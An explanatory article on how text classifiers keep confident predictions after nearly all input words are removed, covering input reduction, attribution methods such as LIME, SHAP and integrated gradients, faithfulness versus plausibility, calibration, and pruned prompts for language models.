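# Text classifiers fooled by random or irrelevant words, and what this means for trusting their explanations

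## What text classifiers use and what explanations claim about them

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative review, or supported or refuted claim. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from examples that people have labelled. They often reach high accuracy, but researchers have repeatedly found that they can give a confident label based on words irrelevant to the task, or keep a label after nearly every relevant word is deleted. Nobody can read a network's reasons from its millions of parameters, so separate software produces explanations, usually by marking the words that supposedly led to the label. The classifiers' odd behaviour raises the question of how far people should trust these explanations.

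Here, a *feature* is a unit of input whose influence someone measures, in practice a word or a token (a piece of a word). A feature is *irrelevant* if it gives a human reader no reason for the label. For example, the word "the" is irrelevant to whether a film review is negative, even if a classifier relies on it heavily.

### From tokens to a probability

Logistic regression is the easiest classifier to follow, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, treat a neural network as a stack of such classifiers. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, positive if the feature counts as evidence for a label and negative if it counts against. It adds up the weights of the features present, plus a constant, and gets a number $z$. This number is the log-odds of the label, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

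$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Log-odds of 0 give a probability of 0.5, and log-odds of 3 give 0.953. Above 3, the curve is nearly flat, so further evidence barely changes the probability. This matters for explanations, as the worked example below shows.

A neural classifier ends the same way but does much more beforehand. Take BERT, a widely used language model. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces, as *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) describes. BERT turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and its layers, twelve in the base version, then rework every vector in the light of the others. In the set-up of *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019), the classifier takes the final vector $\mathbf{h}$ of a special marker at the front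 of the text, which stands for the whole sequence, and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get one score per label. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p(c \mid \mathbf{h}) = \frac{\exp(W_c\mathbf{h})}{\sum_{c'}\exp(W_{c'}\mathbf{h})}$$

With two labels, this is the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores, so BERT also has log-odds for "negative". But we can't in general split those log-odds into a fixed amount per word, because the layers have mixed the words together, and "not" can change what "dull" contributes.

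Training adjusts $W$ and all of BERT's own parameters only to raise the log-probability of the correct label. The objective has no term for the words that a person would cite as evidence for that label. A word gains influence if it helps to predict the label in the training data, for whatever reason.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a support vector machine (an older type of classifier), rather than a neural network, to sort newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of the messages held back from training. The explanation of its prediction for one message listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". On that data, the word alone gives log-odds of about 4.6 in favor of "Atheism", which makes it excellent evidence for the classifier to use.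 The held-out messages came from the same collection, so the high accuracy did not reveal that the classifier relied on such words.

### How explanations assign credit

A toy classifier can illustrate the methods. It labels the sentence "the film was dull and slow" as either "negative" or "positive". The word "dull" adds 2 to the log-odds of "negative", "slow" adds 1, and the other four words add 0. The total is 3, so the confidence in "negative" is 0.953.

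An *attribution* is an explanation that gives each word a score for its influence on the prediction. The most direct method is *leave-one-out*, which deletes a word, runs the classifier again, and records the fall in confidence. Without "dull", the log-odds drop to 1 and the confidence to 0.731, a loss of 0.222. Without "slow", the confidence is 0.881, a loss of 0.072. Deleting any of the other words leaves the confidence unchanged, so deleting a word at random lowers it by (0.222 + 0.072)/6, or 0.049, on average. "Slow" supplies a third of the evidence, but deleting it lowers the confidence only about one and a half times as much as the average deletion, because "dull" alone keeps the confidence near the flat part of the curve. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) uses a similar score, the relative change in the log-likelihood of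 the correct label. This score can be negative, when the classifier gives the correct label a higher likelihood without the word.

*Gradient scores* avoid the reruns. The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each input number, and the usual score multiplies it by the input's value, by analogy with weight times feature in a linear model. But the slope describes the network only at the input where it is computed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the variable's score is zero even though it caused the whole rise in output.

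*Integrated gradients*, their remedy, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ (for text, vectors of zeros) to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the full difference between the output on the text and the output on the baseline.

*LIME*, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of the text with randomly chosen words deleted and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original and limiting how many words the model can use. The linear model's weights are the explanation. LIME doesn't need access to the classifier's internals, but if the classifier is strongly non-linear even near the original text, there may be no linear model that fits it well.

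*SHAP* comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who borrowed the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Imagine adding the words one at a time and noting how much each changes the output on arrival. A word's score is its average change over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the words in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ is the set of all words, then

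$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

On the toy sentence, with each word's presence as a number between 0 and 1 and an absent word contributing nothing, four of the methods give these scores for the confidence in "negative":

| Method | "dull" | "slow" | other words | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.222 | 0.072 | 0 | 0.293 |
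| Gradient times input | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.136 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.302 | 0.151 | 0 | 0.453 |
| SHAP | 0.301 | 0.151 | 0 | 0.453 |

(Totals come from unrounded scores. LIME is omitted because its scores depend on the sampling and weighting.) All the methods shown give the same ranking, but only the integrated gradients and SHAP scores add up to the full rise in confidence from 0.5, with no words, to 0.953. This classifier is about as easy to explain as any. In a real network, the methods can also disagree on the ranking, partly because each must define what it means for a word to be absent. A method can delete the word, replace it with zeros, or average over other words that might have appeared in its place. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys such methods and concludes that all of them rely on assumptions of this kind.

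A *rationale* explains a prediction by selecting a subset of the words, without scoring them. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) trains two networks together: a generator that selects words and an encoder that predicts the label from those words alone. More recent work, such as *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023), calls the encoder a "predictor". The training loss penalises wrong predictions, long selections and scattered ones. The generator is not trained on words selected by people. Keeping the top few words from any attribution also produces a rationale.

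### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation that are easily confused. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its prediction, and *plausibility* is how convincing it looks to people.

Suppose a second toy classifier gives log-odds of 3 to "film" and 0 to every other word. On "the film was dull and slow", its confidence in "negative" is 0.953, the same as the first classifier's. An explanation that marks "dull" and "slow" would be plausible for both classifiers but faithful only to the first. The faithful explanation for the second is "film", which looks ridiculous. An explanation can therefore look ridiculous because it accurately describes a bad classifier, and somebody who sees only the highlighted word can't tell whether the classifier or the explanation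 method is at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues had this problem when they looked for ways to evaluate attributions. Every empirical test they could think of could not separate the classifier's faults from those of the explanation method, or from side effects of altering the input.

Plausibility is the easier of the two to measure: ask people to mark the words that justify the label, and count the overlap. For faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg argue, human judgement is no use, since a person who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Researchers mostly turn to deletion instead. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for rationales, set out the two standard measures. Write $m(x)_j$ for the model's probability for its predicted label $j$ on the text $x$, $r$ for the words in the explanation, and $x \setminus r$ for the text without them.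 Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

*Comprehensiveness* is the fall in confidence when the explanation's words are removed, so higher is better. *Sufficiency* is the fall when only those words are kept, so lower is better. For the first toy classifier, the one-word explanation "dull" has a comprehensiveness of 0.222 and a sufficiency of 0.072. The pair "dull" and "slow" gets 0.453 and 0, the best possible. For the second classifier, the same pair gets 0 and 0.453, which shows that the explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

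With attributions, one has to decide how many of the top words to count. DeYoung and colleagues either set this number to the average length of the human rationales in the dataset, or delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the effects.

Some researchers count changes in the label instead of changes in confidence. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024), an explanation scores on comprehensiveness if the label changes when its words are removed, and on sufficiency if the label stays the same when only its words are kept. Higher scores are better for both. Counting labels can give different results from measuring confidence. Removing "dull" lowers the first toy classifier's confidence by 0.222 but leaves the label at "negative", so the most important word in the sentence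 scores zero on comprehensiveness when only label changes count.

These numbers are hard to interpret alone, so both groups also report a *random baseline*, the score that the same number of randomly drawn words would get on the same test. On the toy sentence, one random word has an average comprehensiveness of 0.049 and an average sufficiency of 0.351, compared with 0.222 and 0.072 for "dull". A baseline does not fully fix the weaknesses of deletion tests. For example, a sentence with most of its words missing is an out-of-distribution input, meaning that it is unlike the texts in the training data.

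### Three meanings of "random features"

People say that random words fool text classifiers, and they mean at least three different things by it.

Some experiments do choose words at random, including those that train a classifier on a random tenth of each text and those that compare an explanation's words with a random baseline. If we keep three of the six words of the toy sentence at random, 16 of the 20 possible draws include "dull", "slow" or both, which is enough for the first classifier to predict "negative". This is not a flaw in the classifier, because more than one word carries the evidence and a random draw often includes some of it.

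In other work, a search selects the words, and they only look random to people. A 20-word text has 2^20 subsets, more than a million, and an algorithm that searches them for one that keeps the label may well find one that no reader would accept as a reason. This proves that such a subset exists, but not that a typical subset would also keep the label, and a random draw would probably never have found it. Input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the prediction stays the same, is one such search.

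An experimenter can also deliberately insert a nonsense word into the training data so that it determines the label. This is called a *planted feature*. Because the experimenter knows the right explanation in advance, a method that fails to mark the planted word is wrong, and the error can't be blamed on the classifier. The meaningless answers that mislead language-model judges (language models that grade the output of other models) are also deliberate, but they are given to a judge already in use, and they test the judge more than any explanation of it.

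Experiments in which the explanation changes while the prediction stays the same do not fit neatly into any of the three. They test whether the explanation is as stable as the prediction.

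## Predictions that survive the removal of almost every word

Leave-one-out measures how removing a single word changes a prediction. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important remaining word for as long as the model gave the same answer, a procedure they called *input reduction*. In most cases this left one or two words that made no sense to a reader, although it should leave the words that the answer depends on. The models were about as confident on these reduced texts as they had been on the full ones.

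### How input reduction works

Let $f(y \mid x)$ be the model's probability for its predicted label $y$ on the text $x$, and let $x_{-i}$ be the text without its $i$-th word. The importance of that word is its leave-one-out score:

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

In each round, the algorithm scores every remaining word, deletes the one with the lowest score and runs the model on the rest. It repeats this until the model's prediction changes, then restores the last word it deleted and stops. The algorithm doesn't use the correct label. It preserves wrong predictions as well as right ones, so the model's accuracy on the reduced texts always equals its accuracy on the originals.

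The method behaves as one would hope on the toy sentence "the film was dull and slow". The first four rounds remove "the", "film", "was" and "and", which all score 0. The fifth removes "slow", leaving "dull" with a confidence of 0.881.

Each round scores the words afresh, so the losses add up along the way. If $g_t$ is the score of the word deleted in round $t$, and $T$ rounds take the text from $x^{(0)}$ to $x^{(T)}$, then

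$$f(y\mid x^{(0)}) - f(y\mid x^{(T)}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

At each step, the algorithm deletes the word whose removal lowers the model's confidence the least. Deleting a word can also raise the confidence, and the algorithm removes such words first. Input reduction therefore searches for short fragments on which the model stays confident.

Scoring words by actual deletion takes one run of the model per word. Feng and colleagues used the gradient-times-input score instead, the dot product of a word's vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ and the slope of the output with respect to that vector:

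$$g(x_i \mid x) \approx \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i} f(y \mid x)$$

This estimates, to first order, how much the model's confidence would fall if the word's vector shrank to zero. Computing it for all the words takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and Feng and colleagues report that it selected the same words for removal as the exhaustive method.

Always deleting the least important word can lead to a text where no other word can be removed without changing the prediction, even though a different order of deletions would have produced a shorter one. To find shorter fragments, the researchers added beam search, which keeps several partly reduced versions at once and considers deleting any of the $k$ least important words from each. For a text of $L$ words, they set $k$ to $\max(1, \min(5, L-3))$, so it was 5 for texts of eight or more words and smaller for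 shorter ones.

### The "Broncos" question

One of their examples comes from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages, where each answer is a stretch of text from the passage. This passage describes where two American football teams practiced before the Super Bowl. The Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility, and the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. The model picks the first and last words of its answer separately, so it has a confidence for each.

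| Question | Confidence (first word, last word) | Removed next |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 | Where |
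| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 | |

The model answers "Stanford University" every time. "Broncos" is the only word that identifies the team, but the gradient score ranks it as the least important of the ten or so words in the question. Without it, nobody could answer with any certainty, yet the model's confidence hardly changes for five deletions. Confidence drops sharply at the sixth, but the answer stays the same, and the stopping rule checks only the answer.

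The passage may explain how the model reaches its answer without the team's name. It says the Broncos "practiced" at Stanford, while the Panthers "used" a facility. A model that matches "where did ... practice" with "practiced at" would answer Stanford whether or not the question named a team. If this guess is right, the fragment still gives the model a usable cue even though it fails as a question.

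### What people made of the fragments

Feng and colleagues ran the procedure on three tasks with two-part inputs, shortening only one part. In SQuAD, which pairs a question with a passage, they shortened the question. In SNLI, where a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, they shortened the hypothesis. In VQA, which pairs a question with an image, they shortened the question. The models (DrQA, BiMPM, and one called Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer) all read text with LSTMs, an older type of network that transformers such as BERT have since displaced, so the numbers are dated.

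Reduced questions averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD and 2.30 on VQA, and reduced SNLI hypotheses averaged 1.50. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. When "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The paper focuses on tasks with two-part inputs because one word is so clearly insufficient for them, but it also mentions similar results on two single-text tasks, review sentiment and quiz questions.

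To test whether the fragments were as useless as they looked, the researchers gave crowd workers 200 examples per task that the model had got right. One group saw the originals and another saw the reduced versions. In a separate test, workers saw the original next to two shortened versions of equal length, one made by input reduction and one by deleting words at random, and chose which shortened version they preferred.

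| Task | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on reduced inputs | Preferred reduced to random cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

F1 measures the word overlap between the given answer and the correct one. People's scores fall steeply on SQuAD, on VQA and for entailment. They barely fall for the neutral class, perhaps because "neutral" is a natural label for a fragment that tells you little. People who saw a fragment of a contradicting hypothesis still chose the right label three times in five, compared with one in three for random guessing among the three labels.

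The preference test is easy to misread. Outside VQA, workers chose the reduced version about as often as the random one, so the surviving words looked random to them. But the words weren't random, because a search had chosen them using the model's output at every step. The test also didn't measure what the model would do with the random version.

### Overconfidence, shifting heatmaps and a repair

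Feng and colleagues give two causes, the main one being overconfidence. The training texts include no fragments like "did", so training never penalises a model for being confident about them, and the model doesn't learn to lower its confidence when the input stops making sense. To check whether the models had trained for too long, since confidence tends to grow late in training after accuracy has stopped improving, they ran input reduction on the versions of DrQA saved after every pass through the training data. The early versions gave similar results.

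Their other cause concerns the explanation, which can change a great deal when the prediction hardly changes. For a small change $\delta$ to the input,

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta, \qquad \nabla f(x+\delta) \approx \nabla f(x) + H\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Input reduction chooses deletions that make the $\nabla f\cdot\delta$ term small, but nothing keeps $H\delta$ small, and a gradient explanation is made of $\nabla f$. Leave-one-out scores can jump as well. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word in one round and the least important in the next, after the loss of a single other word. This helps to explain how a word that an explanation of the full text would have highlighted can be missing from the reduced text.

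If overconfidence is the trouble, one can train it away. They collected the reduced versions $\tilde{x}$ of all the training texts and trained the models further to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} \mathbb{H}\bigl(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\bigr)$$

Here $\mathbb{H}$ is the entropy of the model's output, $-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, which is highest when all labels are equally likely. The first sum is the ordinary training objective. The second trains the model to give high-entropy outputs on the fragments, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA.

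After this *entropy regularisation*, reduced questions on SQuAD grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, hypotheses on SNLI from 1.50 to 2.20 and questions on VQA from 2.30 to 2.87. Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed (on SQuAD it was 77.41 before and 78.03 after). The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. People also did better on the new fragments, with their F1 on SQuAD rising from 31.72 to 51.61, though their accuracy on neutral SNLI hypotheses fell from 52.66 to 50.50.

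They also trained models on fragments of the same lengths made by removing words at random. This neither raised accuracy nor made the reduced inputs longer. The repair worked only with the fragments that the search found, which is further evidence that the model responds to them differently than to random fragments.

### Better-calibrated models show the same effect

The overconfidence account makes a prediction. Models with more trustworthy confidence should be harder to reduce, and their fragments should make more sense.

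Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, tested BERT and XLNet, two transformers pretrained on large amounts of general text. Earlier work had found such models better calibrated and better at recognising unusual inputs. On six question-answering datasets, where the original questions averaged 8 to 19 tokens, the reduced questions still averaged only 1.05 to 2.65 tokens. On SQuAD, BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the original in 85% of cases. Large-scale pretraining therefore does not remove the effect. The SQuAD result also shows that BERT is overconfident on fragments, even if it is well calibrated on normal text, and to that extent it agrees with Feng and colleagues.

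Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2023), in *Revisiting Pathologies of Neural Models under Input Reduction*, measured calibration directly. Their task was fact verification, in which a classifier reads a claim and a piece of evidence and labels the claim as supported, refuted or, in one of the three datasets, lacking enough information. They trained RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, on COVIDFACT (3,263 training examples about the pandemic), FEVER (178,059 examples) and VITAMINC (121,700 examples).

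Their version of input reduction differs in removing tokens, which can leave half a word behind. It also deletes the token whose gradient is smallest in size, regardless of sign, so it isn't designed to favor deletions that raise the confidence. It uses no beam search and cuts only the claim. The confidence still stays high. One refuted claim was "Raspberry pi about to avoid ventilators for coronavirus victims", while the evidence reported that the makers of the Raspberry Pi were raising production to help supply ventilators. The word "avoid" makes the claim false. The reduction removed it and left "ators for av irus", which the model still classified as "refuted" with a confidence of 0.989.

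The average hides large differences between labels. These are the mean claim lengths in tokens, before and after reduction:

| Dataset | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDFACT | 19.7 → 11.9 | 20.5 → 3.1 | |
| FEVER | 10.4 → 4.9 | 10.9 → 4.9 | 11.4 → 1.9 |
| VITAMINC | 10.7 → 2.6 | 10.7 → 1.9 | |

Kruengkrai and Yamagishi conclude that when words are removed from a claim, supported claims have to stay longer than others to keep the same prediction. The difference is very clear on COVIDFACT and slight on VITAMINC. On FEVER, it appears only between supported claims and those labeled "not enough information". They suspect that the cause is how people build such datasets. The builders usually alter true claims to get false ones, and the alterations leave traces that a classifier can learn.

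Another possible reason, which does not depend on traces, is that the classifier answers "refuted" whenever a claim contains nothing that matches the evidence. It has to label every input, even an empty claim. A refuted claim could then lose nearly all its words without changing label, and the remaining words would not be evidence for anything, while a supported claim would have to keep enough words to match. Longpre and colleagues found something like this on SQuAD, where the most common reduced question, in 40% of cases, was empty, and the model gave the same answer from the passage alone. Running the fact-checking models on empty claims would show how much of the difference between labels comes from such default answers.

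To test the overconfidence account, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi used the *expected calibration error*. A well-calibrated model is right on 95% of the predictions that it makes with a confidence of 0.95. To measure how far a model is from this, one sorts its $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence (they used 20) and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins $B_i$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{|B_i|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_i) - \text{conf}(B_i)\bigr|$$

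They then trained models with several methods that discourage extreme confidence. Label smoothing sets the training target for the correct label slightly below full probability. The confidence penalty rewards entropy in the model's predictions on ordinary training texts. Their own method combines the two. They also tried all three with the extra term computed only on reduced claims. The confidence penalty in that form is Feng and colleagues' repair. Each table cell gives the calibration error in percentage points, followed by the average length of a reduced claim in tokens.

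| Training | COVIDFACT | FEVER | VITAMINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.2 / 5.8 | 2.4 / 4.1 | 4.0 / 2.4 |
| Label smoothing | 9.8 / 5.2 | 1.8 / 3.7 | 1.9 / 2.4 |
| Confidence penalty | 7.3 / 4.7 | 1.5 / 3.7 | 2.6 / 2.3 |
| Both combined | 6.6 / 5.2 | 2.0 / 3.5 | 1.7 / 2.3 |
| Label smoothing on reduced claims | 7.4 / 6.1 | 1.9 / 6.5 | 4.2 / 3.9 |
| Confidence penalty on reduced claims | 13.5 / 6.2 | 2.1 / 6.8 | 4.1 / 4.2 |
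| Both on reduced claims | 10.6 / 7.2 | 2.1 / 7.0 | 4.1 / 4.3 |

On COVIDFACT, the combined method cut the calibration error by more than half, and the reduced claims got shorter. They did not get longer in any of the nine cases where the regularisation used ordinary texts. On FEVER and VITAMINC, the models were slightly underconfident in the top bin, where most of their predictions fall, and the claims still shrank to between two and four tokens. Only training on the reduced claims themselves made them longer. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi add that this worsens calibration, which is mostly true when each method is compared with its counterpart on ordinary texts. Compared with ordinary training, however, it lowered the calibration error on COVIDFACT and FEVER and raised it only marginally on VITAMINC.

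Longer fragments do not necessarily make more sense. In COVIDFACT, a false claim differs from the true one in a single salient word, so it is easy to check whether that word remains. Among correct predictions, it remained in 49.5% of the reduced claims after ordinary training and in 60.1% after Feng and colleagues' repair. The method with the longest fragments, at 7.2 tokens, kept it in only 36.5%.

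Feng and colleagues' overconfidence account concerns inputs that no person would write, whereas calibration error is an average over normal test inputs. They had already pointed out that temperature scaling, a standard way to correct confidence with one number for the whole model, would not help with particular inputs such as the reduced ones. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi show that good calibration in the usual sense does not make the fragments sensible. The models are still more confident about the fragments than a person would be, but this nearly restates the finding, and it is a fault only if the fragments really contain no evidence.

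### Do the fragments contain evidence?

A method closely related to input reduction gives quite different-looking results. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, look for *sufficient input subsets*. They fix a confidence threshold $\tau$ and call a set of words $S$ sufficient if $f(x_S) \geq \tau$, where $x_S$ is the text with all other words masked. They mask a word by putting the average word vector in its place, because they found that vectors of zeros disturbed the predictions more. The aim is a collection of sets that do not overlap and meet three conditions:

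1. Each set is sufficient without the others.
2. No smaller set inside it is sufficient.
3. The words outside the collection, taken together, are not sufficient.

Checking all subsets is infeasible, so the algorithm repeatedly masks the least important remaining word until none are left. It continues after the confidence first drops below $\tau$, because the confidence may recover later. It then restores the words in reverse order until the confidence reaches $\tau$ again. The restored words form the first subset. The algorithm masks them and repeats the process on the other words, until those no longer reach $\tau$.

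At a threshold of 0.7, the toy sentence has two sufficient subsets, "dull" (0.881) and "slow" (0.731). At 0.9, the only sufficient subset is "dull" and "slow" together. Input reduction would return "dull" in both cases and would not show that "slow" alone is also enough for the label.

The threshold also handles default answers. If the model already reaches $\tau$ with every word masked, the algorithm returns nothing, on the grounds that no part of this text is responsible for the decision. Input reduction would still return a fragment of the text.

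Carter and colleagues tried this on beer reviews, with an LSTM that predicts the reviewer's rating of the aroma and other qualities. The subsets mostly look like reasons for the rating, such as "smell amazing wonderful", "grapefruit mango pineapple" and "creme brulee". The task probably explains part of the difference from Feng and colleagues' results, because one word can convey a verdict on a beer, as "amazing" does, but not the meaning of a question. Requiring high confidence must also help.

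Even here, the model often disagreed with human readers. Annotators had marked the sentences about aroma in some of the reviews, but in many cases those sentences alone were not enough to preserve the LSTM's prediction. The subsets also depended on the model as well as the text. When Carter and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the same reviews, the subsets from one network usually fell short of the threshold on the other, although the two performed about equally well.

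Three years later, Carter, Jain and colleagues reported in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021) that the same approach produced nonsense on photographs. They kept the 5% of pixels in each image that mattered most to a classifier and blanked out the rest. A network trained on whole images from the CIFAR-10 collection classified these remnants with 92.5% accuracy, the same as for whole images, while four people averaged 19.2%. On a random 5% of the pixels, the network got 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing among ten classes. They then added a test that the work on input reduction had lacked, training new networks on only the selected pixels. These networks also reached 92.5% on the selected pixels of unseen test images. They conclude that the pixels contain patterns that go with the labels throughout the dataset, and they call it *overinterpretation*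 when a classifier finds strong evidence in parts of an image that mean nothing to people.

Kruengkrai and Yamagishi repeated the test on text. They compared claims shortened by input reduction with claims of the same length made of randomly sampled tokens, keeping the evidence attached in both cases.

| Trained on | Tested on | COVIDFACT | FEVER | VITAMINC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original claims | Original claims | 82.7% | 96.2% | 94.2% |
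| Original claims | Random claims | 56.9% | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| Reduced claims | Reduced claims | 81.4% | 94.1% | 90.7% |
| Random claims | Random claims | 74.8% | 79.4% | 72.2% |

The second row shows what the search contributes. The ordinary model loses 26 to 32 points of accuracy on randomly chosen tokens but almost none on reduced claims of the same length, as the algorithm guarantees. The third row is their evidence that the fragments contain valid patterns, because a fresh model trained only on fragments does almost as well as one trained on full claims.

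That evidence is weaker than it looks. The search keeps tokens that preserve the first model's prediction, which is nearly always the true label, so the selection itself carries information about the label beyond what the tokens contribute. The most obvious example is length. On COVIDFACT, supported claims keep about 12 tokens and refuted ones keep 3, so a new model could classify many claims correctly from their length alone. The random claims have the same lengths, which may partly explain why a model trained on them reaches 74.8%. The image experiment avoids the length problem because every image kept 5% of its pixels, but the positions of those pixels could still reveal the label.

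A better test is to give the fragments to a model that was not used to choose them and has never been trained on fragments. Feng and colleagues did this on a small scale, and another SNLI model gave the same prediction on 81.3% of 150 reduced hypotheses. Without a figure for random cuts, it is hard to say how impressive that is. Longpre and colleagues included that comparison when they reduced questions with a model trained on one dataset and tested them on a model trained on another. On average, the second model's score on the reduced questions was 46.6% of the way from its score on random cuts to its score on full questions. So the fragments contain something an independent model can use, but they recover less than half of the score lost to random cuts.

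The same tokens also tend to survive when a model is retrained with a different random seed. The reduced questions from two BERT models that differed only in their seed overlapped by 57.1%, compared with 13.8% for random cuts. People also did slightly better with BERT's fragments than with random ones, giving exactly correct answers 32% of the time compared with 17%. In the image study by Carter and colleagues, by contrast, the pixels one network selected worked poorly for another. The first network classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design reached 25.8% on them.

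If the fragments hold useful signals, training a model to ignore them should reduce its accuracy. Longpre and colleagues tested this by applying a simplified form of entropy regularisation to BERT. Average F1 fell by only 0.2 points on the dataset a model was trained on, but by 2.7 points (±1.1) on 12 other datasets. These larger losses ranged from 0.6 points for a model trained on HotpotQA to 5.9 for one trained on SearchQA, though the model trained on SQuAD became 3.1 points better at resisting misleading sentences planted in the passage. Feng and colleagues had checked accuracy only on the datasets that the models were trained for, where the drop is small.

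The words left after removal seem to give the model real but partial evidence for some predictions, while other predictions seem to be default answers. A model that uses "practice" to find where a team practiced has learned something true about questions and passages, but it is wrong to remain just as confident when the team's name is removed.

### Pruned prompts for language models

Nobody seems to have repeated the exact 2018 experiment on a large language model. The closest recent work prunes other parts of the prompt, usually the worked examples that show the model what to do, and leaves the text to be classified unchanged.

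Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, deleted tokens from such examples and kept the deletions that improved accuracy on a small held-out set. The pruned prompts read like gibberish, but in experiments that included classification they matched or beat prompts from the best automatic methods. An instruction pruned to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer" raised the score of an older model, InstructGPT, on arithmetic problems from 81.5% to 86.7%. The attribution methods they tried did not reliably identify which tokens to cut. Greedy deletion in different orders ended at different prompts with different accuracies, which is a reason not to read too much into the one fragment that input reduction returns. Good fragments exist but are rare, as with the shorter texts of 2018. When they drew 1,000 pruned prompts at random for each of two classification tasks,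 very few did better than the greedy search, whereas an evolutionary search with the same budget found many more that did.

The text that survives heavy cutting can still be meaningful. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) minimised one 1,749-character prompt for six language models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. The prompt showed the models how to translate programming instructions into logical formulas, so the task was not classification. Their algorithm removes chunks of the prompt if the output stays the same without them, and tries smaller chunks when it can remove no more. On average, it removed 65.3% of the characters. Most of the removed text was prose and notes on how the examples were related, while labels, constraints and logical expressions survived more often. The larger models generally tolerated deeper cuts, up to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B,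 but the most heavily cut prompts worked worst on other models. The study used only one prompt, so it is hard to know how far these results generalise.

Results are more mixed when words are removed without checking how each cut affects the model's output. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) reports that most models do as well as before on four language tasks after an attribution method removes 20% of the prompt. *LLM-Microscope* (2025), however, found that language models lost accuracy when only stopwords, articles and punctuation were removed, and that they lost most on a test where the relevant facts are scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of other text. Those experimenters did not search for a shortened version of each text that the model could still handle, which probably explains why a model can do without two-thirds of a prompt in one experiment but lose accuracy in another when only minor words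 and punctuation are removed.

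## A classifier trained on a random tenth of each text

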